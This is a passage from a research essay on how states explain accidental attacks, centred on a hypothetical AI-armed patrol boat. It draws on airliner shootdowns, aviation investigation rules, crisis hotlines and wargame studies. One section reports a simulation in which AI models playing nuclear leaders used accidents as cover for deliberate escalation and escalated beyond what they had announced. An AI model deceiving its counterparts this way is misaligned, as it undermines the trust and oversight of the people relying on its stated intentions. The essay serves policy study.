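The accusation softened in one respect. On 18 September the ministry's spokesman said that the Israelis "deliberately staged this provocation", according to TASS. Five days later he said that the pilots' actions "either lacked professionalism or were an act of criminal negligence", as quoted in Israel Defense's *Russia*, which implies that the pilots had not meant to get anyone killed. It is impossible to tell whether the Israeli evidence caused the change, and Putin had already spoken of a chain of tragic accidents, as The Daily Star's *Russia says 'misled' by Israel in plane downing over Syria* reports. The ministry also continued to accuse Israel of misleading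 it.

An Israeli military official said afterwards that the two air forces would streamline their line of communication. Neither China nor Russia accepted the explanation it received, but neither used force against the country it blamed. The patrol boat's owner could tolerate such a public rejection as long as the rival did not retaliate with force.

### When the fault lies in the software

After the Belgrade embassy bombing, Pickering could describe a simple fix. The United States had updated its databases and would require its agencies to report whenever an embassy moved. A navy that blames a neural network has a harder time reassuring its rival, because it is admitting that every boat with the same software may make the same mistake.

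Suppose, again with invented numbers, that forty boats run the model and each has a 1 in 200 chance of firing wrongly each day. If the boats fail independently, the chance that at least one fires wrongly tomorrow is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. The rival's admiral may therefore be fully convinced that the first attack was an accident and still order captains to shoot at the next patrol boat on sight. Better proof of a malfunction makes another accidental attack seem more likely. Recalling the boats removes that danger. It is also one of the more informative signals available that the attack was a mistake, since a navy that wanted to press its blockade by force would be reluctant to withdraw its boats in the middle of it.

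There is also no obvious culprit for the rival to see punished. The owner could discipline whoever chose the threshold of 0.90 or sent the boat out without requiring approval for each shot, but these people may have followed every procedure. Admitting a malfunction can also reduce support at home. *Algorithmic Aversion*, a survey experiment with a large American sample, found that people's attitudes towards autonomous weapons depended significantly on how error-prone they thought these weapons were compared with human-operated ones.

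A more troubling possibility is that the owner benefits from having a weapon it can't fully control. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state could credibly threaten something suicidal, such as nuclear war, by making a "threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where a slip is more likely, and the other may give in out of fear. Sending unpredictable armed boats into a blockade could work similarly.

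A rival that suspects this can accept that the shots were a malfunction and still treat them as hostile. As with the choice of threshold, the boat's log can't show whether the suspicion is correct, so the owner would need its testing records.

The suspicion has a weak point, though, because a risk puts pressure on a rival only if the rival knows about it. A navy that kept its boats' faults secret gained no leverage from them before the incident. Once four people are dead, everyone knows about the faults, and leaving the boats at sea becomes the kind of threat Schelling described, whether or not the owner intends it. The owner can give up that leverage only by recalling the boats.

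*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether handing control to a machine makes a threat stronger. British participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Putin threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO sends missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Russia's leaders kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. The table compares the automated threat with the one under human control.

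| | 800 UK adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (0.6 points) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
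| Perceived chance of a nuclear launch by mistake | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (1.6 points) |

States have some incentive, then, to advertise a weapon that nobody can call off. The members of Parliament, who are the most relevant group because they are closest to real decisions, did not think the automated threat was more likely to be carried out, but they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less certain of their estimates, or thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine.

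The results for accidents could help or harm an accident claim. A public that expects automated weapons to misfire may be quicker to believe that one has, but it may also ask why the owner deployed the weapon at all, particularly if the owner had boasted that no human could stop it. The participants judged a nuclear threat before anything had gone wrong, so the study can't show which reaction would be stronger.

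### Experiments with accidents

In Payne's simulation, three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The program sometimes simulated an accident by replacing a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one. It told that model the move had been an accident but showed the opponent only the move. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games.

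Some models tried to exploit their own accidents. Claude reasoned that an accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". After an accident made Gemini look reckless, it planned to use that image to secure its territorial gains. If players think this way after real accidents, a rival is right to be wary even when the accident claim is true.

The opposite error, mistaking deliberate escalation for an accident, also occurred. Claude often escalated further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", as though Claude couldn't control itself. Payne concludes from Claude's private reasoning that it was a deliberate strategy, and GPT-5.2 lost that game decisively. A government that believes in accidents too readily may be harmed by a rival's deliberate escalation.

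Newer models have replaced these three, which were also odd stand-ins for governments. None of them chose even the smallest of the eight available concessions in any game, whereas the United States expressed regret for the Belgrade embassy bombing within a day.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame that more closely matches the patrol boat case, played by 214 human experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president during a standoff between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Teams were told that the weapon's accuracy was either high or low, and that its crew was either well or poorly trained. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it misfired, killing members of the Chinese militia.

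The teams' choices differed significantly depending on whether China was trying to escalate or to preserve the status quo after the deaths, but neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training had a significant effect. A rival that answers an accident claim with threats may therefore change what the weapon's owner does next, perhaps discouraging the conciliatory steps that would have shown the claim to be true. The teams' answers may also have been shaped by the president's instructions, which ranked avoiding escalation third, after protecting American lives and the ships.

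These experts played the side that had fired. Participants in three surveys by Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) in effect did the same. The surveys, reported in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, measured how much Americans blame drone operators for mistakes that kill civilians, depending on how autonomous the drone is. Evidence about the victims' side comes from research on other kinds of attack. *Can you have it both ways* reports an experiment with a fictional, unclaimed terrorist attack. Its results support the theory that victims are more likely than outsiders to feel anger, and that anger makes them confident about whom to blame even when the evidence is limited. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang found strong evidence in survey experiments that an attempt to coerce people can provoke them into greater resolve, possibly for reasons of honor, vengeance and reputation. Such anger would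 make it harder for the patrol boat's owner to be believed in the first hours, before it has much evidence to offer.

None of these experiments puts people in charge of the country that lost the cutter and varies what the other side gives them. A wargame could do this fairly easily by offering some teams an apology, others a recall and others an opened log, then asking each team how likely it is that the attack was deliberate. The answers would replace at least some of the invented percentages in the Bayes example with measured ones.

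## What do airliner shootdowns show about denial and admission?

Several governments have been in the position of the country that lost the cutter, after a foreign military shot down an airliner carrying their citizens. The state that fired had to decide whether to admit it, usually before it knew exactly what had gone wrong. Civil aviation also has standing rules on who investigates, which navies lack.

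### How civil aviation investigates a crash

Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating aircraft accidents. ICAO, the United Nations agency that maintains these rules, describes the sole purpose of an Annex 13 investigation as preventing further accidents, while blame is a matter for the courts.

The state where the aircraft crashed leads the investigation, though it can hand it to another. It must notify the states where the aircraft was registered, where the airline is based, and where the aircraft was designed and built. Each of these states may appoint an accredited representative, according to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airline pilots' federation. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, says these representatives can visit the scene and examine the wreckage. A state whose only link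 to the crash is that its citizens died has much less access. It may send an expert to review the facts that the lead state releases and follow the investigation's progress.

An airliner carries two recorders, one for cockpit sound and one for flight data such as height, speed and heading. The lead state must have them read without delay, and can use a laboratory abroad if it lacks the equipment. For accidents that draw heightened public attention, the lead state should publish a preliminary report within 30 days. It then sends a draft of the final report to the other participating states, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. The final report should appear within a year if possible. If it doesn't, the lead state must publish a progress statement on every anniversary of the crash.

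Thirty days is a reasonable time to warn airlines about a faulty part, but most crises would be over by then. The Chicago Convention also applies only to civil aircraft, not to state aircraft, which include those in military, customs or police service. When a missile hits an airliner, Annex 13 therefore gives foreign investigators a claim to see the wreckage, but whether they may ask about the missile battery is open to dispute. If a military drone or an uncrewed patrol boat were the only craft involved, nobody would have any rights under Annex 13.

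### Korean Air Lines 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul, and killed all 269 people on board. The airliner was passing near a military base on Sakhalin Island, 360 miles off its planned course (Sayle, 1993, *Closing the File on Flight 007*).

Moscow first said that an unidentified plane had entered Soviet airspace, that fighters had tried to guide it to an airfield, and that it had flown on towards the Sea of Japan. The statement left out the missiles. But American and Japanese listening stations had recorded the fighter pilot's radio transmissions. On 5 September Reagan (1983) called the attack a "crime against humanity" in a televised address, and the next day American diplomats played the recordings to the UN Security Council. The Soviet government acknowledged the same day that its fighter had stopped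 the flight, but it did not call this a mistake and insisted that the airliner had been spying for the United States.

The recordings proved who had fired. They were a poorer guide to what the pilot and his commanders had believed, and here the American account went too far. Reagan said that no pilot could have mistaken the plane for anything but an airliner. Yet American intelligence analysts had concluded within days that Soviet air defense probably took it for a US reconnaissance plane, one of which had been flying off Kamchatka that night. Washington also had to correct its transcript. On 11 September the State Department said that the pilot had reported firing bursts from his cannon before he launched the missiles, a detail that its first version lacked and that gave some support to the Soviet claim of warning shots. (The pilot later told the newspaper Izvestia that he had carried no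 tracer rounds, so the airliner's crew probably saw nothing.)

Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders within about two months, while other Soviet ships pretended to search elsewhere to mislead the Americans and the Japanese. That December the defense minister and the head of the KGB advised the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to keep the recorders secret. The data did not prove that the flight had been spying, and both men feared that the West could use it at least as well as Moscow could. Soviet leaders kept up the pretense for the rest of the decade, and Mikhail Gorbachev assured Western investigators that no such records existed. An internal review of the Soviet archives, Martynov's *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)*, was still marked "Top Secret" in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

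Russian President Boris Yeltsin released the documents that autumn and, according to The Moscow Times, regretted "that our country did not tell the truth about what happened". On a visit to Seoul in November (Los Angeles Times, *Yeltsin to Seoul*, 1992), he handed over the recorders without the original tapes. The following month ICAO's 36-state governing Council decided to complete an inquiry it had begun in 1983 and asked all parties for the originals. Russia supplied them in January 1993, and the French accident bureau in Paris read them.

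The tapes showed that the airliner was off course because its crew had flown on a constant compass heading since shortly after a refuelling stop in Alaska, apparently without noticing that the autopilot was not following the planned route. The tapes could not show why the Soviets had fired, so ICAO's investigators depended on Soviet military material for that. According to ICAO (1993), the Russians gave them a map of the radar tracking, three original tracings of the plots that showed the airliner and the fighters, 93 photographs of wreckage and a description of the fighter's gun. ICAO concluded that Soviet commanders had assumed the plane was an American intelligence aircraft and had not made every effort to identify it.

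So the Soviet Union could have argued that the attack was a mistake, though a reckless one, but it gave up that argument to defend its story about spying. Western governments suspended flights by the Soviet airline Aeroflot, and already poor relations between Moscow and Washington got worse during one of the most dangerous autumns of the Cold War. In 1984 ICAO's members agreed to amend the Chicago Convention to forbid the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

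### Malaysia Airlines MH17

The Netherlands and Australia later relied on that article in a case against Russia over Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014. Separatists backed by Russia were fighting the Ukrainian army there. All 298 people on board died, and 196 of them were Dutch.

The aircraft came down in Ukraine, which delegated the investigation to the Netherlands. The wreckage lay in separatist territory, where Dutch investigators could not work safely for months. But the separatists handed over the flight recorders within days, and Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch read them. The flight data was normal until it stopped abruptly. The voice recording also ended abruptly, but in its last 20 milliseconds the four cockpit microphones picked up a burst of sound. Because the sound reached them at slightly different times,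 investigators could work out that it came from outside the aircraft, above the left side of the cockpit.

In October 2015 the Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 as a Buk, a Soviet-designed surface-to-air missile, partly from bow-tie-shaped fragments of a kind found in its warhead. The board calculated that the missile was launched from within an area of 320 square kilometres, and left the question of who fired it to a separate criminal inquiry. Investigators from five countries ran that inquiry jointly, using intercepted phone calls and residents' photographs and videos of a Buk launcher on the road. They traced the launch to a field under separatist control and, in 2018, traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade based in Kursk.

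Russia gave several conflicting accounts. Four days after the crash, its defense ministry presented radar data that it said showed a Ukrainian attack jet close to the airliner. In 2015, the Buk's Russian manufacturer said that a Buk had hit the plane, but that it was fired from a village under Ukrainian control. The ministry then published radar data that it said showed no missile coming from the separatist side, and in 2018 it produced documents saying the missile had gone to a unit in Ukraine in 1986. Each account took effort to check, and perhaps that was enough for Russia's purpose. A domestic audience that hears four accounts may conclude that nobody knows what happened, even if foreign investigators decide that the government is lying.

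Despite Russia's denials, a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian in their absence in November 2022 over the downing of MH17, and acquitted a fourth man. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025), the Council of ICAO agreed on 12 May 2025 that the claims the Netherlands and Australia had brought against Russia in 2022 were "well founded in fact and in law". On 9 July the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible. Russia has appealed against the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice and has never accepted responsibility. According to The Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17*, the Netherlands and Australia had asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate with them, and relatives of the dead wanted any peace deal over Ukraine to include an acknowledgment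 from Moscow.

The European judges thought the crew had most probably mistaken MH17 for a military aircraft, and the Dutch court had also considered a mistake likely. Russia never made this argument, though it was its best one, because it would first have had to admit that its launcher was in Ukraine. An AI-involved incident could put a government in the same position. If the patrol boat had been operating somewhere its owner denied sending any boats, or in a mode its owner had publicly sworn never to use, truthfully explaining the accident would reveal that the owner had lied about the boat's location or mode.

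### Ukraine International PS752

Iran faced fewer such obstacles in January 2020. It had just fired missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops, in retaliation for the US killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, and expected the Americans to hit back. On the morning of 8 January, one of its air defense units shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 a few minutes after take-off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

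Iranian officials blamed a technical fault and denied that a missile was involved. On 9 January Canada, which had lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, said its intelligence pointed to an Iranian surface-to-air missile. A video that appeared to show a missile striking the plane was also public by then. Wings (2021), a Canadian aviation magazine, reports that Iran admitted the shootdown three days after it happened and called it an accident. By then someone had bulldozed the crash site, before foreign investigators could reach it.

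The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran published the detailed explanation in July 2020, in its *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020). The report is probably the closest existing example of what the patrol boat's owner would have to write, because it describes how a weapon's sensors and its operator together misidentified a harmless object as a target. The defense publisher Janes (2020) identifies the weapon as a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle that carries both radar and missiles.

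After a Tor unit moves, its crew must realign the system to north. According to the Iranian report, this crew did not do this properly, so every direction on the operator's screen was off by 107 degrees. The airliner was approaching from the direction of the airport, roughly southeast, at a bearing of 143 degrees. The screen showed it at 250 degrees, in the west-southwest, the direction of Iraq, so an airliner climbing away from the airport looked like something flying towards Tehran.

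| Time (UTC, within about 3 seconds) | What happened, according to the Iranian report |
|---|---|
| 02:43:56 | The operator detects a target |
| 02:44:21 | He tries to report it to the coordination center, but the message does not get through |
| 02:44:41 | Having had no reply, he fires a missile |
| 02:44:59 | The missile's fuse triggers near the aircraft, and its radio signals stop |
| 02:45:11 | The radar is still tracking the target, and he fires again |
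| 02:48:23 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The operator fired 45 seconds after detecting the airliner. Throughout that time, the airliner was on a normal path and sending the signals that identify a civil flight. The report presents the shootdown as a chain of four events: the misalignment, the lost message, the operator's decision that the target was a threat, and his decision to fire without permission. If any one of these had not happened, the passengers would have lived.

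Investigators read the flight recorders in Paris, at the same bureau that had read the Korean tapes. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB confirms completion of download and preliminary analysis of recorders* (2020) says that the work began on 20 July, more than six months after the crash. FlightGlobal reported that both recorders showed an ordinary flight until the first missile, then ran for another 19 seconds while the crew discussed the state of the aircraft. They stopped about six seconds too early to register whether the second missile hit. The recordings confirmed part of the Iranian timeline and removed any suspicion that the pilots had done something odd, but they held no evidence about the Tor unit's alignment, its lost message or its operator's reasoning.

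### Why a plausible explanation left people dissatisfied

Canada's safety board repeatedly asked for accredited representative status but never got it, so its staff could not listen to the cockpit recording or work on the flight data directly. When Iran published its final report in March 2021, the board took the unusual step of commenting publicly. Fox and Van Themsche (2021), in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, called the misalignment a "plausible explanation" for which Iran had provided no evidence. They wanted to know what caused the misalignment, how the unit checked its calibration, what training the operator had, and why the communications failed. Iran's investigators replied that military activities were outside the scope of Annex 13. The Canadians disagreed, but no one had the authority to settle the dispute, and Iran held the documents.

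The Canadian government also set up its own forensic team, with access to classified intelligence. *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021) reports that the team thought it likely that the unit was misaligned and that the operator mistook the airliner for a hostile target. The team knew of nothing to contradict the claim that he fired without approval, and it found no evidence of premeditation. The government thus broadly accepted Iran's account of what happened and whether it was ordered, although the prime minister calls that account "disingenuous, misleading and superficial" in his message to the families at the front of the report.

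The dispute was about the other two questions. The Canadian forensic team argued that a misalignment alone should not have led to the shootdown of an airliner, because a working chain of command is meant to catch such errors. The unit had been deployed for six hours, and nobody had corrected the misalignment. Eight other aircraft had left Tehran after Iran's missile attack without being shot at, and some of them may also have appeared in the wrong place on the operator's screen. According to Iran's final report, the unit had been on standby for more than an hour. That might explain why the operator ignored earlier flights, but the Canadian team found it hard to believe that a force on high alert would have left the unit on standby.

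The technical account hardly touched on an earlier decision. Iran had placed missile units on high alert beside an international airport and left the airspace open, with military approval of each departure as the only safeguard. The relatives were asking who had decided that. An explanation that starts when the crew forgets to align the radar leaves those people out, just as the patrol boat's log, which starts after the threshold was set at 0.90, leaves out whoever set it. The Iranian investigators had a respectable reason for avoiding blame, since Annex 13 requires it, and their introduction makes the sensible point that witnesses hide things when they fear punishment. But to the families it must have seemed that the guilty party was declining to discuss what it had done wrong.

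Iran said in a footnote that its military had taken measures on each link of the chain, and that these had reduced the likelihood of a similar event "to an improbable level". The footnote does not name any of the measures.

Small inconsistencies further damaged Iran's credibility. Janes noticed that the July report gave the target's false course as 52 degrees in the text and 56 on the map. Only the map fits the report's stated error of 107 degrees, because the airliner's true course was 309 degrees, and adding 107 gives 416, or 56 after subtracting a full circle. The final report then changed the error to 105 degrees. Differences this small could easily come from rounding or radar measurements, and few people would care about them in a trusted report. But a Ukrainian official had already told AFP that the July account was not very credible because Iran had changed its story too often, as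 SBS reported in *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane*. The Border Mail quoted Ralph Goodale, who advised Canada's prime minister on the case, complaining to reporters that the full story was still missing "the hard evidence to back it up". In 2023 Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice.

Canada also tried to change the rules. In a 2022 paper to the ICAO assembly, it and dozens of other states pointed out that Annex 13 did not fully address cases in which the state leading an investigation may have brought the aircraft down. Such a state has a conflict of interest whatever it does, because others can read any delay or omission as an attempt to escape responsibility. ICAO's Council adopted an amendment on 27 March 2026. It clarifies that investigators must have unrestricted access to all the evidence and encourages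 a state in this position to delegate the investigation, invite observers, or publish verified facts early. The amendment does not apply until 23 November 2028, and a state can decline to take these last three steps without penalty.

### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

Russia had less control over the evidence in the most recent case. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 was trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defenses were firing at Ukrainian drones. Something badly damaged the plane. The crew flew it across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. The 29 survivors could describe what they had heard and felt, and the tail section, which was full of holes, was outside Russia. Under Annex 13, Kazakhstan led the investigation, and it sent the flight recorders to Brazil, where Embraer is based.

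Russian officials first suggested that poor visibility or a bird strike had caused the Azerbaijan Airlines crash, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Missiles Exploded Near Azerbaijani Plane That Crashed Last Year, Putin Admits* (2025). Two days after the crash, the airline attributed it to "physical and technical external influence", according to Babel's *Azerbaijan Airlines flight crash*. On the third day, President Vladimir Putin telephoned President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan. He apologized that the incident had occurred in Russian airspace and confirmed that air defenses had been active at the time, but he did not accept responsibility, according to the headline of Fortune's *Putin apologizes to Azerbaijan and admits Russian air defense was working* (2024).

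Aliyev answered on television the next day. He said that fire from Russia had brought the plane down and that he did not believe it was intentional, though Russia had not yet claimed it was an accident. He was angry that Russian officials had spent three days offering absurd theories. He wanted Moscow to admit responsibility, punish those involved and pay compensation, but for the next nine months it did none of these. Relations between the two countries soured, and by July 2025 Aliyev was talking about a lawsuit.

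On 9 October 2025 Putin told Aliyev in person that two Russian missiles had exploded beside the plane, which Arab News' *Putin tells Azerbaijan’s Aliyev how Russian air defenses downed a passenger plane* (2025) describes as his most candid admission yet. He still softened it, saying in remarks quoted by RFE/RL that the missiles had not hit the aircraft directly but had gone off a few metres away, "perhaps as a self-destruction measure". The lack of a direct hit is less of an excuse than it sounds, because many anti-aircraft missiles, including the one that brought down PS752, are built to explode near their target and riddle it with fragments.

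The Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries closed the matter on 15 April 2026. Their *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), published by Azerbaijan's ministry, attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" over Russia. Meduza's *Russia and Azerbaijan say they have settled all issues* (2026) notes that the ministries did not specify how they had resolved compensation. Azerbaijan had dropped its demand for punishment, according to JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences* (2026).

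### Did admitting it early help?

| Flight | First official account | When the state admitted firing | Who had the recorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007 | Fighters tried to guide the plane, which flew on | After 5 days | The Soviet Union, in secret, then Russia |
| MH17 | Ukraine was to blame | Never | Separatists for a few days, then the Dutch-led investigation |
| PS752 | Technical fault | After 3 days | Iran, until the reading in Paris |
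| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | Poor visibility or birds | After 9 months | Kazakhstan |

None of these governments volunteered an accurate account. Moscow in 1983 and Tehran in 2020 admitted firing only after a foreign government announced that it had evidence. A rival learns very little from an admission at that stage, because a state that had attacked on purpose would also stop denying what everyone could see. Iran took three days, which looks quick beside the other cases, but in that time officials issued denials and bulldozers cleared the site. Critics then cited both as reasons to doubt even the true parts of Iran's account. The four cases can't show how far a government would be believed if it admitted a shootdown before anyone accused it. Iran Air 655 comes closest, since the United States admitted firing on the same day, but it got the details badly wrong.

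The comparison between Iran and Russia suggests that a good technical explanation may not settle a dispute. Iran published a timeline accurate to within a few seconds and still ended up in court, while Russia reached a settlement with Azerbaijan after offering a few sentences and no public account of why its crew fired. Aliyev could close the case himself and had reasons to repair relations with a powerful neighbor, whereas Canadian ministers had to answer to bereaved families who could speak freely. For the patrol boat's owner, its rival's politics will probably matter at least as much as the quality of its own engineering report.

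Outsiders were good at establishing what had happened without the shooter's help. They used radio intercepts in 1983, residents' videos and warhead fragments in Ukraine, intelligence and a video in Tehran, and the wreckage at Aktau. Much of this evidence depended on where the aircraft came down and who was watching. A cutter patrolling a blockade line before sunrise has few bystanders, but its surviving crew would be witnesses, whereas three of these flights had no survivors.

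### What a flight recorder cannot say about a weapon

All the recorders in these cases came from the victims' aircraft. They showed that the Korean crew had lost its way, that MH17 was flying normally and that the pilots of PS752 had done nothing to provoke an attack. The equivalent in the patrol boat case is the cutter's radar and radio recordings, which could prove that it fired only warning shots but would not show why the boat's network gave those shots an attack score of 0.93.

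The patrol boat's log is closer to the Tor unit's records. Iran evidently had some of those records, because its report gives the time, to the second, when the operator tried to send his message and mentions a notice on his system that the second missile had failed. Iran published its conclusions but withheld the data. An AI weapon might record far more than a Tor does, including the scores behind each decision, but its owner could still withhold that data and publish only conclusions.

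Misidentification was also easier to believe in these cases than it would be after an attack on a cutter. Hardly any government gains from killing a planeload of strangers, so even Aliyev and the Canadian forensic team, who had good reason to be angry, assumed a mistake from the start or soon concluded there had been one. But the boat's owner might well have wanted to hit a coast guard cutter that was challenging a blockade.

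## Do hotlines carry explanations in time?

An honest account of the patrol boat's attack is useless until the rival's leaders receive it. A channel between rivals has to reach someone who can act on the message. It also has to convey the technical facts in a way the other side will believe. Governments have set up many such channels since 1963, mostly for nuclear accidents and collisions at sea, but have used them less than one might expect.

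### How the channels work

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to arrive. The two governments then quickly agreed on a direct line (Miller, 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*), which opened on 30 August 1963. It connected teletype machines, which print text typed at the other end, rather than telephones. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. Engineers later added satellites, fax and, in 2008, email.

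Drennon (1977), a US Air Force colonel, explained the hotline procedure to the White House in *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis*. The president had to approve every outgoing message, and the duty officer at the Pentagon terminal had to confirm the text with the White House before operators sent it in English. Two or three urgent sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes. Translating an incoming Russian message took about ten. A question and its answer would therefore take around half an hour, plus the leaders' thinking time. That is too slow to stop a missile in flight, but fast enough for a government deciding whether to retaliate over a coast guard cutter.

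The hotline is only a conduit, as Miller points out, and leaders have also used it for more than reassurance. They exchanged twenty messages during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. President Lyndon Johnson tried to convince Moscow that he was restraining Israel. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, complained that Johnson's information about a halt to the fighting in Syria was "not borne out", and later threatened military action. In 1971 Henry Kissinger sent a message over the line to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow.

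The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) gave the line a more specific purpose by committing the two countries to warn each other about certain nuclear accidents. Negotiators prepared it alongside the satellite upgrade, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline*. A 1976 protocol, which Drennon attached to his paper, made the warnings faster. Each side kept prepared texts, so a sender had to transmit only a code word and a number.

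| Code | What it tells the other side |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident may involve a nuclear detonation |
| ATOM 222 | Our warning systems have detected unidentified objects; please clarify |
| ATOM 333 | Someone is interfering with our warning systems or their communications; please clarify |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch has sent, or may send, a missile with no nuclear weapon beyond our territory |
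| ATOM 555 | We have detected an unexplained nuclear incident and want to avoid misreading your actions; please clarify |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and we want you not to misread our actions |

The codes took effect in March 1977 and may have stayed secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). ATOM 444 is the closest to what the patrol boat's owner would need, because it covers a conventional weapon that has gone somewhere unintended. But the prepared text ends by promising further details, which someone would still have to write.

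The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up, handle more routine traffic. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that staff keep the line open day and night and test it every two hours. The American center belongs to the State Department and the Russian one to the defense ministry. The senators who first proposed the centers wanted them to help manage crises and to watch for events that could lead to a nuclear incident. The governments agreed to a narrower role, and most messages are notices that a treaty requires, such as a missile's move to another base. Of the nearly 5,000 notifications that the American center exchanged with all its partners in 2022, only 12 counted as service or miscellaneous messages.

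A 1972 agreement required American and Soviet captains to keep clear of each other's ships and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at them. The two navies exchanged information about collisions through their naval attachés and met every year to review incidents. The US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 schedules talks about safety at sea but sets no rules for captains. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take it as evidence that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow, and both see some use in it. Such talks suit engineers who need months to understand a fault, but they can't do much on the morning of an attack.

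China and the United States also have the Defense Telephone Link, which connects their defense ministries. A call requires 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. If the patrol boat's owner requested a call the minute the boat fired, the call would take place two days later.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet launch. The same warning appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated a Soviet attack, which NORAD was using to test its computers, had somehow moved into the live warning display, though the press reported that someone had loaded the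 wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent President Jimmy Carter a detailed account of the false alarm, which is attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but within a minute officers had noticed that the warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars had detected nothing either. In less than six minutes a conference of duty officers judged the attack false. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. A hotline query to Moscow could hardly have brought a reply before the Americans had worked out for themselves that there was no attack.

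Explaining the alarm to Moscow took much longer. On 13 November the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered an oral message from Leonid Brezhnev, which Secretary of State Cyrus Vance (1979) passed to Carter that evening. Brezhnev was willing to suppose the alarm was an error ("Let it be so"), but he asked what kind of mechanism made such an error possible. He had read that nobody informed Carter or Brown during the alarm, and said this only made matters worse. He also thought the computer was a poor excuse, because people ultimately made the decisions. The patrol boat's owner would face the same objection about whoever set the threshold at 0.90.

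Officials in Washington then argued about the tone of the reply. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, William Odom told his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, that the message was "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". NATO was about to decide on new nuclear missiles for Europe, and Odom wanted a sharp answer because he expected Moscow to use the false alarm to turn Europeans against the missiles. Marshall Shulman, who advised Vance on Soviet policy, objected in a State Department memorandum (1979) that Americans would worry too if the Soviets had a similar false alarm. He called one draft "gratuitously snotty" and offered a plainer one, in which Carter would have called the concern understandable, said that the press accounts were incomplete, and agreed that there should be no errors in such matters.

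Vance approved the harsher version by accident and did not want to reopen the question. Meanwhile, American diplomats briefed the NATO allies using talking points from the State Department's 28 November *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979). The diplomats said that part of a recorded test had gone out to other commands by mistake, and that everyone had recognized it as false within six minutes. But the briefing attributed the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert that never happened.

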